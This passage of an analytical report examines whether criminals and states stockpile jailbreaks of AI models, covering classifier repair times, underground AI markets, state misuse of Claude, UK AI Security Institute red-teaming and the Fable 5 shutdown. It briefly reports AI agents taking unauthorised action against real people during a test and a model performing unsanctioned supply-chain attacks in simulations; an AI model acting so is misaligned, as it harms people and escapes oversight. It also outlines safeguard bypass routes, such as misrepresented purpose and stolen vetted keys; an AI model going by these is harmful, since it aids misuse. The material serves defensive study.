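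Anthropic still looks at some past use. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. The people behind these operations were already trying to use Claude for harm, whereas a group that is waiting for a better model has no operation to disrupt.

A large failure inside Anthropic is another reason to be cautious about what a developer would notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even the less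 sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report. According to thezvi, the August report raised the risk rating from February's "very low" to "low". There is no sign that an attacker used the gap to work on a weapon. But Anthropic took 11 months to close the gap, which was in its own system and affected 133 million exchanges. A secret jailbreak that one group tries a few times a year would be far harder to notice.

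It also shows that a well-resourced attacker may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. An attacker could try to get a job at such a company or steal one of its access keys. Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and searches for leaked keys. It considers this route unlikely to succeed but "not implausible". A saved jailbreak is less useful to an attacker who expects to get in this way.

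### How long repairs take

Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, its response depends on how widely known the technique is, how good the resulting answers are, what a fix would cost and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. In 2025 Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. In tests, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. If a sophisticated attack revealed a fundamental weakness, the company might have to develop a new kind of defence or redesign the system, which would take weeks to months.

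The company predicted that the public would have access to a highly effective universal jailbreak on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. By February 2026 it knew of no such day in more than six months, which was much better than it had predicted. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers had reported privately, and it was still working on the most recent one.

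A repair normally has to wait until the developer has seen the jailbreak, because the quick method starts with examples of the attack. Tightening the classifiers without an example would also block more harmless requests. When Anthropic tested its rapid method, the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of questions that included advanced biology. Doing this for every suspected jailbreak would soon make the model unusable for biologists.

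Faster repairs therefore do little about a jailbreak that is still secret. If someone keeps one secret for a year and Anthropic fixes it ten days after learning of it, the jailbreak has worked for 375 days. Halving the repair time would reduce that to 370. The repair time matters more once the holder begins to use the jailbreak. Someone who needs months of help with a biological weapon could lose access after a week or two, provided Anthropic notices. A hacker who needs only one session may have finished by then. If the weakness takes months to repair, both could have enough time to finish.

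Deeper repairs threaten a stockpile more, because they can close jailbreaks that the developer has never seen. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak developed by US and British government testers. It evaded standard detection methods, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A state that had been saving a related technique could have lost it without anyone else learning that it existed.

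Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes another redesign. A check that uses little compute examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's requests and the model's answers. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for this system when Anthropic described it. The company also changes its classifiers repeatedly for other reasons, including cost, and usually runs a dedicated bounty before making a significant change. Some of these changes may accidentally block saved jailbreaks, while a cheaper classifier could introduce a new weakness.

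## What criminals and state-linked groups buy, sell and use

Most of the products criminals buy to misuse AI are cheap, and many are not jailbreaks. Sellers on underground forums offer ready-made prompts, subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots and stolen accounts. Developers have also caught state-linked groups using ordinary AI models for spying and hacking. These sales and cases are the best public evidence of how attackers use methods of bypassing safeguards.

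### The market in 2026

Underground sellers rarely build their own models. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, found that most products rely on jailbreaks of commercial models, adapted open-weight models, or a new interface on someone else's service. The best-known brand is WormGPT. Its creator shut down the original in August 2023, but sellers still use the name for products that share none of its code. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of these products and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

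The table below gives advertised prices. The June 2026 prices come from ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the 2025 prices from The Record, and the September discount from Google's threat researchers.

| What sellers offered | Advertised price | Date | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT-style chatbots | €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private set-up | 2025 | Two ran on Grok and Mixtral |
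| A WormGPT copycat | $15 or $50 a month | June 2026 | Only that the advertisement existed |
| Accounts meant for vetted security staff | $140, rising to $600 | June 2026 | Only the advertisement, though one forum user claimed to have paid $500 |
| Keys that give software access to several developers' models | 80% below the official price | June 2026 | Only the advertisement |
| Access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Up to 97% off | September 2026 | Google's researchers found the offers |

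The lower WormGPT price in 2026 does not show that jailbreaks have become cheaper, because the two products sold under that name may have little else in common. Rapid7 also treats all such prices as rough guides, since fraud, rebranding and police action keep changing them.

Some products work. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus, a subscription service, could generate malware (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026)). Others are not what buyers expect. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes research that found Kriminal.ai, which advertises to cybercriminals on the open web and has five price tiers, was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. In December 2026 experts told the Russian newspaper Ведомости that buyers of supposed hacking AI were overpaying for ordinary, safe models (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети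 под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026)).

Selling access to mainstream models has become a large trade of its own. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times in September that hackers were increasingly selling stolen logins and running their own models on other people's servers. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, discounts reach 97%, at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account.

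Some people who buy access illicitly don't want to cause harm. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who openly sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although the developers ban this in China. Their customers may only want a good model for ordinary work.

The accounts meant for vetted security staff compete more directly with jailbreaks, because developers relax some restrictions for people who defend computer systems. One forum user said these accounts were the only stable option, even though Fable 5 was smarter. If the accounts on sale are real, a criminal who can get enough help from a $600 account has little reason to pay much more for a jailbreak that may soon stop working.

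Open-weight models reduce the value of a jailbreak further. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Their software looked at the models and data used to build each model and inferred whether it lacked safeguards. They checked 84 of the identified models by hand, and all were uncensored. Yet they found only 32 related listings on three underground forums. Sellers may see little profit in something that anyone can download, especially since experienced forum users teach newcomers to build their own versions.

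ReliaQuest found that many criminals were moving to uncensored open-weight models because these behave predictably and run privately, even though the best commercial models produce better work. Criminals who have already decided that a weaker model is good enough have little reason to wait for a stronger commercial one.

### What sellers claimed when Fable 5 came out

On June 8, 2026, a Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day. On June 10, a Russian-speaking user of the forum ReHub claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions on computer security topics. He posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak, so other forum members did not have to buy it. On a different forum, a user asked whether anybody had tested a jailbreak on the new models, and mentioned that cheap jailbreak prompts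 were for sale on Telegram.

ZeroFox collected these posts in a report dated June 16. It found no offers of Fable 5 jailbreaks on Telegram, and the Telegram user who claimed to have many other jailbreaks gave no prices. ZeroFox did not independently confirm that any of the jailbreaks worked. 0DIN's finding that 11 of its own jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 makes the ReHub claim plausible, but does not show that the ReHub jailbreak worked or how much dangerous help it unlocked.

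If the ReHub jailbreak was real, its owner gave away a technique for one of the most capable public models within a day of the model's release. This is the opposite of stockpiling, though any reputation he gained might help him sell something later.

### What academic researchers have measured

The fullest independent study of these forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They found 97,895 relevant discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in an archive kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They later extended the data to July 10, 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read a further sample to see what had changed.

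Interest in chatbots sold specifically for crime fell after early 2024, and forum users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By late 2024 many were frustrated because working jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. In 2026 jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, but the techniques had become more elaborate, and more people were running scams offering fake access to Claude.

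A one-week half-life is about a thirteenth of the three months that a saved jailbreak needs under the essay's formula. This is strong evidence against saving a jailbreak that is already on a forum, but weaker evidence about secret ones, because developers have fewer chances to notice them.

Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that criminal chatbots helped beginners learn hacking or build working tools. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". AI was more useful for fraud, spam and social media bots, and for routine programming by people who could already code. The researchers concluded that safeguards help even when people can get past them, because the extra effort and cost make large-scale misuse harder.

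Some security vendors give a more alarming account. Flashpoint (2026) says that AI tools trained for cybercrime were widely available in the first half of 2026 for people to run on their own computers. Both accounts could be true, since a tool can be easy to get but not very useful. But Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of success as well as advertisements, so their study is the better guide to what the tools achieve.

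Much of the information about prices and products comes from companies that sell protection against the threats they describe, such as ReliaQuest, Rapid7, ZeroFox and Flashpoint. They have more reason to publicise frightening products than to publish a report that finds nothing. But Rapid7 dismisses many of the smaller brands as short-lived scams, and ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile. A commercial motive is less likely to explain these findings, since neither makes the threat look bigger.

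An older study, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), shows that the market had similar problems from the start. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dated from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that offered malicious AI services. These led them to 14 services, and they also studied 198 projects on two public websites that host chatbots. The commercial services cost from $5 to $199, while a traditional malware seller charged $399. WormGPT's sellers took in more than $28,000 in two months. But when the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, none of the three sellers gave them access.

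*AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* also describes tests of attack code that some services produced. The researchers tried 22 programs against call-centre software with known flaws, and none succeeded. On a practice website, seven of 39 programs carried out a successful attack, though not on the flaws the researchers had specified. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what a jailbroken model could do today.

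### Misuse by state-linked groups

In the best-known case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that it targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work, an ordinary method that did not require a rare jailbreak.

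Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a Russian group, GTG-20006, that wanted to steal information. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group used Claude to set up websites, send deceptive emails and keep its access to computers it had broken into, according to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026). This appears to be the suspected Russia-linked campaign against Ukraine described in Vicens and Baptista's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026). The Pioneer does not explain how Anthropic detected the group, and it mentions no new jailbreak. Some of this work may not have triggered the safeguards at all, because setting up a website or sending email is normally harmless.

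An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces (Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*). The case is important to investigate because a state that had saved a jailbreak would have had good reason to use it when the stakes were so high. But the operation's purpose is not evidence of how the group got Claude's help.

Anthropic found that only one of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. State-linked groups were therefore willing to use weaker models rather than wait for the best. But Fable 5 was available for only part of that period, and Anthropic could report only the operations it noticed.

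Other developers' reports from 2025 also describe fairly ordinary misuse. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, Google reported that state-backed groups had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini models without success. OpenAI found groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using ChatGPT to write malware, research targets and produce disinformation. It was later claimed that a China-linked group had used the technique Amazon found on Fable 5. If true, that would be closer to the use of a scarce jailbreak.

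Groups other than states can now run sophisticated operations too. Anthropic concluded in its September report that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop, and one of the report's cases is a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. If that is right, more groups could make good use of a powerful jailbreak, and some might be patient enough to save one for later.

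### What brokers pay for software exploits

Exploit brokers buy secret ways into phones and computers and resell them, mainly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $5 million for a way into an Android phone. A year earlier the Russian company Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for either. Sellers may receive much less than these advertised maximums.

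Anthropic's highest bounty for a universal jailbreak, $45,000, is less than 1% of Crowdfense's lowest price for an iPhone exploit. A broker would not necessarily outbid Anthropic for a jailbreak, however. An iPhone exploit can give a spy direct access to a target's messages, while a jailbreak only gets the buyer a model's help, which they must still turn into an attack. The model's developer might also block the jailbreak soon after the sale, although a broker could limit that risk by paying in instalments for as long as it worked.

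Rapid7 and ReliaQuest describe people who sell jailbreaks and accounts to criminals. Neither describes a broker that buys jailbreaks for governments, but both studied criminal markets, which such a broker would have little need to use. Brokers' own price lists are a better place to look, because brokers have to tell researchers what they want to buy. A high price for a universal jailbreak on such a list would be good evidence that the broker expected to resell it to a well-funded customer.

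Some criminals would rather hire a skilled person than buy a particular technique. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or work with people who can put AI to criminal use. Hiring makes sense if jailbreaks stop working within days, because a specialist can find new ones.

### Using everything, or holding something back

Criminals and states may use any way past safeguards as soon as they have it, because these techniques are cheap and easy to replace. Or the visible market and the known cases may include only techniques that their owners were willing to let defenders discover and block.

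For criminals on open forums, immediate use is the better explanation. Many want money now, their jailbreaks usually fail within a week, and they can switch to an open-weight model or a stolen account. Hughes and colleagues add that anyone with a reliable criminal use for AI could gain status and customers by demonstrating it. They saw plenty of discussion of uses where AI did help, such as spam, but very little about successful hacking. They accept that the most effective users may keep quiet, but would still expect more evidence if the gains were large.

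That argument does not extend to an intelligence agency, which gains nothing by boasting on a forum. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left states and serious organised crime out of their study, and Sophos acknowledges that some attackers may stay off the forums and experiment quietly. The known state-linked cases are also inconclusive, because a state could use ordinary methods for routine spying and save its best jailbreak for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev would advise this if using the jailbreak was likely to expose it.

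When a developer discovers a new jailbreak, it could get better evidence by searching its past conversations for earlier uses. If a group had tried the jailbreak briefly on several models and then waited months before using it in an attack, that would suggest the group was saving it, whereas heavy use as soon as it worked would suggest the group was not. The results would depend on how long the developer keeps conversations and whether it can link different accounts to the same group.

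The timing of attacks on a new model would also help show whether people withhold jailbreaks. If strong, previously unseen jailbreaks appeared within hours of a release and also worked on the previous model, their owners had probably found them earlier. The ReHub post appeared soon enough after a release to raise this possibility, but ZeroFox does not report whether the technique worked on older models. Even if the technique did work on them, its owner might have found it only a few days before the release.

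Prices could show how much buyers value secrecy, since a customer might pay far more than usual to be the only one offered a jailbreak. That customer might still want to use it immediately. Evidence that a group planned to hold a jailbreak back would probably have to come from inside the group, through a leak, a defector or a court case. The Shadow Brokers' leak provided that kind of evidence about the NSA's software exploits, years after the agency had begun using them.

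## A government tester that reports what it finds

The UK AI Security Institute reports the jailbreaks it finds to the developers who can fix them. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, which makes it the best public example of what a state team can do. Its record is much weaker evidence about what secret teams do with the jailbreaks they find.

### The institute and its access to models

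The British government created the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister then responsible for it, said its new name reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million in government money. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year.

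Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the institute later announced agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The full list of models it tests is secret. In *Grok* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, declined on commercial and security grounds to tell Parliament whether the institute had assessed xAI's chatbot before its launch. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model missing from the institute's publications went untested or did badly in a private test.

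The testers often see much more than an ordinary user does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous answers and the exact policy it enforces, and they could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that, for earlier OpenAI models, they had versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. An attacker from another state would lack this access unless it stole it, so the institute's times are probably shorter than an outsider's would be.

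### What the testers have found

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. Its best-known safeguard result compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The institute has since tested newer models, with these results:

| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | What the testers needed |
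|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 2024–2025 | Biological | About 10 minutes | A technique that was already public |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours | A new technique |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | A jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | New jailbreaks in every round of testing |

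The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is real progress, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the best-defended areas, and it is partly because a public technique still worked on the first system. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack models to test them), calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get past those against other harmful requests.

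If the time testers needed to get past the safeguards had kept rising fortyfold every six months, the next generation of models would have taken them about 280 hours, but GPT-5.5 took them six. A state team could therefore still get past a leading developer's defences in a working day. That test covered hacking, so it does not show that progress on biological safeguards stopped.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak also worked when the model carried out multi-step tasks. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also allowed long tasks, including finding software flaws and developing attacks, and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact on public tests.

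The AI Security Institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. In Anthropic's bounty programme and public challenge, most universal jailbreaks had seemed to make answers noticeably worse. The institute's result suggests that a more skilled team can avoid much of this loss. When it compared the two unnamed systems, though, the institute measured whether the models complied, which doesn't show that a novice could have used their answers.

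OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks automatically. Four private organisations had also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before launch. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The institute had more success with GPT-5.6 than FAR.AI did, probably in part because it had special access.

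### Reporting and repair

The institute and the developer usually work in rounds. The testers report a jailbreak, the developer tries to reproduce and block it, and the testers attack the improved system. Davies told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute counted dozens of vulnerabilities found through its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

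Burges Salmon notes that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can act on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Attacks using those flaws depended partly on conventional software vulnerabilities, which are usually easier to fix than jailbreaks.

A reported jailbreak can also help protect later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing, which probably included some of the institute's. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known ones produced a qualifying attack on OpenAI's main test. Astra came out only eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and an attacker who had saved one of the reported jailbreaks, or a close variant, would probably have found that it no longer worked on the new model. OpenAI's search for new techniques did find more jailbreaks,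 which it then worked to block.

Developers sometimes release a model before the government's testers have confirmed that its repaired safeguards work. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's report, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks reported to it and launched the model even though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

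The AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a launch or order a repair. In 2024 it described the companies as "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". In April 2026 Narayan described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions. If a developer ignored a jailbreak, the institute could warn other parts of government or publish a general account of the problem.

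Neither option puts as much pressure on the developer as a deadline does in ordinary software disclosure. A software researcher can credibly promise to publish after 90 days, because users can often protect themselves with a patch or by turning off a feature. Only the developer can patch a hosted model, so publishing a working jailbreak would mostly help attackers. If the institute criticised a slow developer by name, it could also lose its access, which the developer gives voluntarily.

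### What the institute publishes

Some findings reach the public quickly, but there is no standard delay. The AI Security Institute published its assessment of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) appeared 25 days after that model's launch, though the tests took place before release. Neither report was about jailbreaks. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 jailbreak results in its own system card on launch day.

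The institute leaves out details that could help an attacker, and sometimes the name of the model. The New York Times watched the institute's testers get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and agreed not to name the chatbot. Much of the institute's research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the institute aims to publish results where commercial and security concerns allow.

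Withholding a model's name protects users while a jailbreak still works, but it also makes developers harder to compare. A customer who reads that one unnamed system took 10 minutes to break and another took seven hours can't choose the safer one. Once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, the tester has less reason to keep the name secret, unless it would point attackers to a remaining weakness.

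The AI Security Institute sometimes publishes techniques. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Publication can help developers it does not work with prepare, but attackers can read the same research.

The AI Security Institute does not appear to have published a policy for disclosing the jailbreaks it finds. None of the titles on its blog up to October 2026, or on its list of red-team work up to November 23, refers to one. The institute may have agreed terms privately with each developer, but outsiders don't know how long a developer gets to fix a jailbreak, or whether the institute warns rival companies when it also works on their models.

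### The 2025 guidance on bounties and disclosure

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced *From bugs to bypasses*, which advises developers on how to receive such reports from others. According to Professional Security, its two subjects are Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. A "safeguard bypass" is much the same as a jailbreak. The advice draws on the NCSC's toolkit for reporting software flaws and on the institute's experience of judging a large public contest to attack AI agents.

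Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three main principles for disclosure programmes. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and letting participants copy and share their work. Making reports easy to reproduce matters more for AI than for most software, because a model can respond differently to the same request.

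The developer also needs good basic security before it starts the programme, or it may collect reports of dangerous jailbreaks that it can't handle properly. According to the guidance, sorting and managing reports could take considerable work, and having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. A company could advertise a bounty and leave the reports unread, so the number of reports it receives is a poor measure of its security.

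The two agencies still expected these programmes to be useful. They hoped outside reports would keep safeguards effective after a model's release, give researchers practice and encourage responsible disclosure.

The guidance left several practical questions open:

- What else can AI developers borrow from cybersecurity?
- What would persuade people to take part?
- How should a developer repair a weakness once it knows about it?
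- How can organisations cooperate when an attack works on several models?
- How should they judge severity without knowing where a model will be used?
- How public should a programme be?

The institute tests models from competing developers, so it is well placed to notice when one technique works on several of them. Telling every affected company at once would spread a working jailbreak to more people, but telling only one would leave the others exposed. Severity is also hard to judge from a test alone, since a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a public chatbot could be dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's computers.

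### What this suggests about other states

A foreign intelligence agency could probably find universal jailbreaks too. If, without the institute's special access, the agency needed 20 times the six hours it took to find one for GPT-5.5, the work would take 120 hours, or three working weeks for one person. The agency would also need to avoid notice, because OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. An agency with several skilled people and a supply of accounts could spare the time and keep working after a ban.

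Many governments are building the skills needed to find jailbreaks. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed institutes similar to Britain's. Much of this work is ordinary safety research, and having an institute does not mean that a country is saving jailbreaks. But the spread of institutes makes it less likely that only one or two states have people who could find them.

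The institute's speed also suggests that an agency may not need a large stockpile, since it could search for a new jailbreak when needed. Saving jailbreaks makes more sense if finding them becomes much slower, or if the agency must be able to act within minutes in a crisis. Better safeguards could therefore leave fewer groups able to defeat them but give those groups more reason to stockpile.

When a developer fixes a weakness that the institute has reported, the fix can also block jailbreaks that other states have saved for later use. Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards may have done this. How often it happens depends on how often separate teams find the same weaknesses, and neither the institute nor the developers have published a measurement of that.

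Thieves could target the institute because it holds working jailbreaks until developers fix the flaws, and its staff know techniques that might work again. Its security can also fail in other ways. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people during a hacking test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and tightened monitoring with the NCSC's help before resuming most of its work at the end of September. Nobody stole a jailbreak in the incident. A thief would gain much less from a jailbreak that the developer already knew about than the Shadow Brokers gained from EternalBlue.

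British intelligence might keep jailbreaks secret even though the institute reports its own findings to developers. The institute works with the national security agencies, and in May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at GCHQ. Through these connections, intelligence staff could learn about jailbreaks the institute finds, but those would be poor ones to save because a developer that has been told about them can try to fix them. An agency that wanted a lasting secret would do better to find its own, and Britain's Equities Process would let GCHQ keep a flaw if it judged that to be in the national interest. The institute might not know that such a collection existed.

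## Amazon's report and the shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the White House learned of it before Anthropic had fixed it. The next day the US government restricted exports of the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute normally report a jailbreak to the developer, which decides how to respond. Amazon's report instead led to a public argument about how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic and its partners then drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks.

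### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and that the government had not objected.

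On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

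Amazon may not have started the process. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Decoder instead links the 90-minute deadline to the formal order, which it says the White House sent at 5:20 p.m.

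The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving access to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

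Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers not designed for AI systems that the public uses online, and US courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech.

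### When Amazon told Anthropic

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and they place this before Jassy's call with the White House. They give no date or source. Fable 5 had been public only since Tuesday, so if this is right, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice, compared with the months that software makers usually get.

Anthropic's early statements don't make clear how much it knew. CNAS notes that the company said there was only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak, which suggests that it had not yet seen a written report, though it may have meant only the evidence the government had given it. Anthropic had Amazon's report soon after the shutdown, when it shared the report with an outside expert who then spoke to Axios.

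Amazon therefore probably told Anthropic before it told the government, or at nearly the same time. The evidence fits a short private warning to Anthropic, after which officials acted before Anthropic had fixed the problem, though the episode is often described as Amazon bypassing Anthropic.

### What the two sides said

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, gave the government's version on X. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

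Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results. In its public statement, the company said that "a narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

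In both versions, the government asked Anthropic to act and Anthropic did not immediately do so. Calling this a refusal to fix the jailbreak may be unfair if the company had only 90 minutes. Anthropic can create and check a new classifier in a few hours, but deploying one can take days, so withdrawing the model was the only step it could have completed in time.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the demonstration.

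Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it. More importantly, the comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, but not that the technique works only on easy ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access to one borderline behaviour and no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no attempt to use it on harder targets.

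Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with what Amazon had written. Amazon's researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask, and she thought AI models had to be able to answer them. The Decoder reports that she called the method "Defense Oriented Prompting" rather than a jailbreak.

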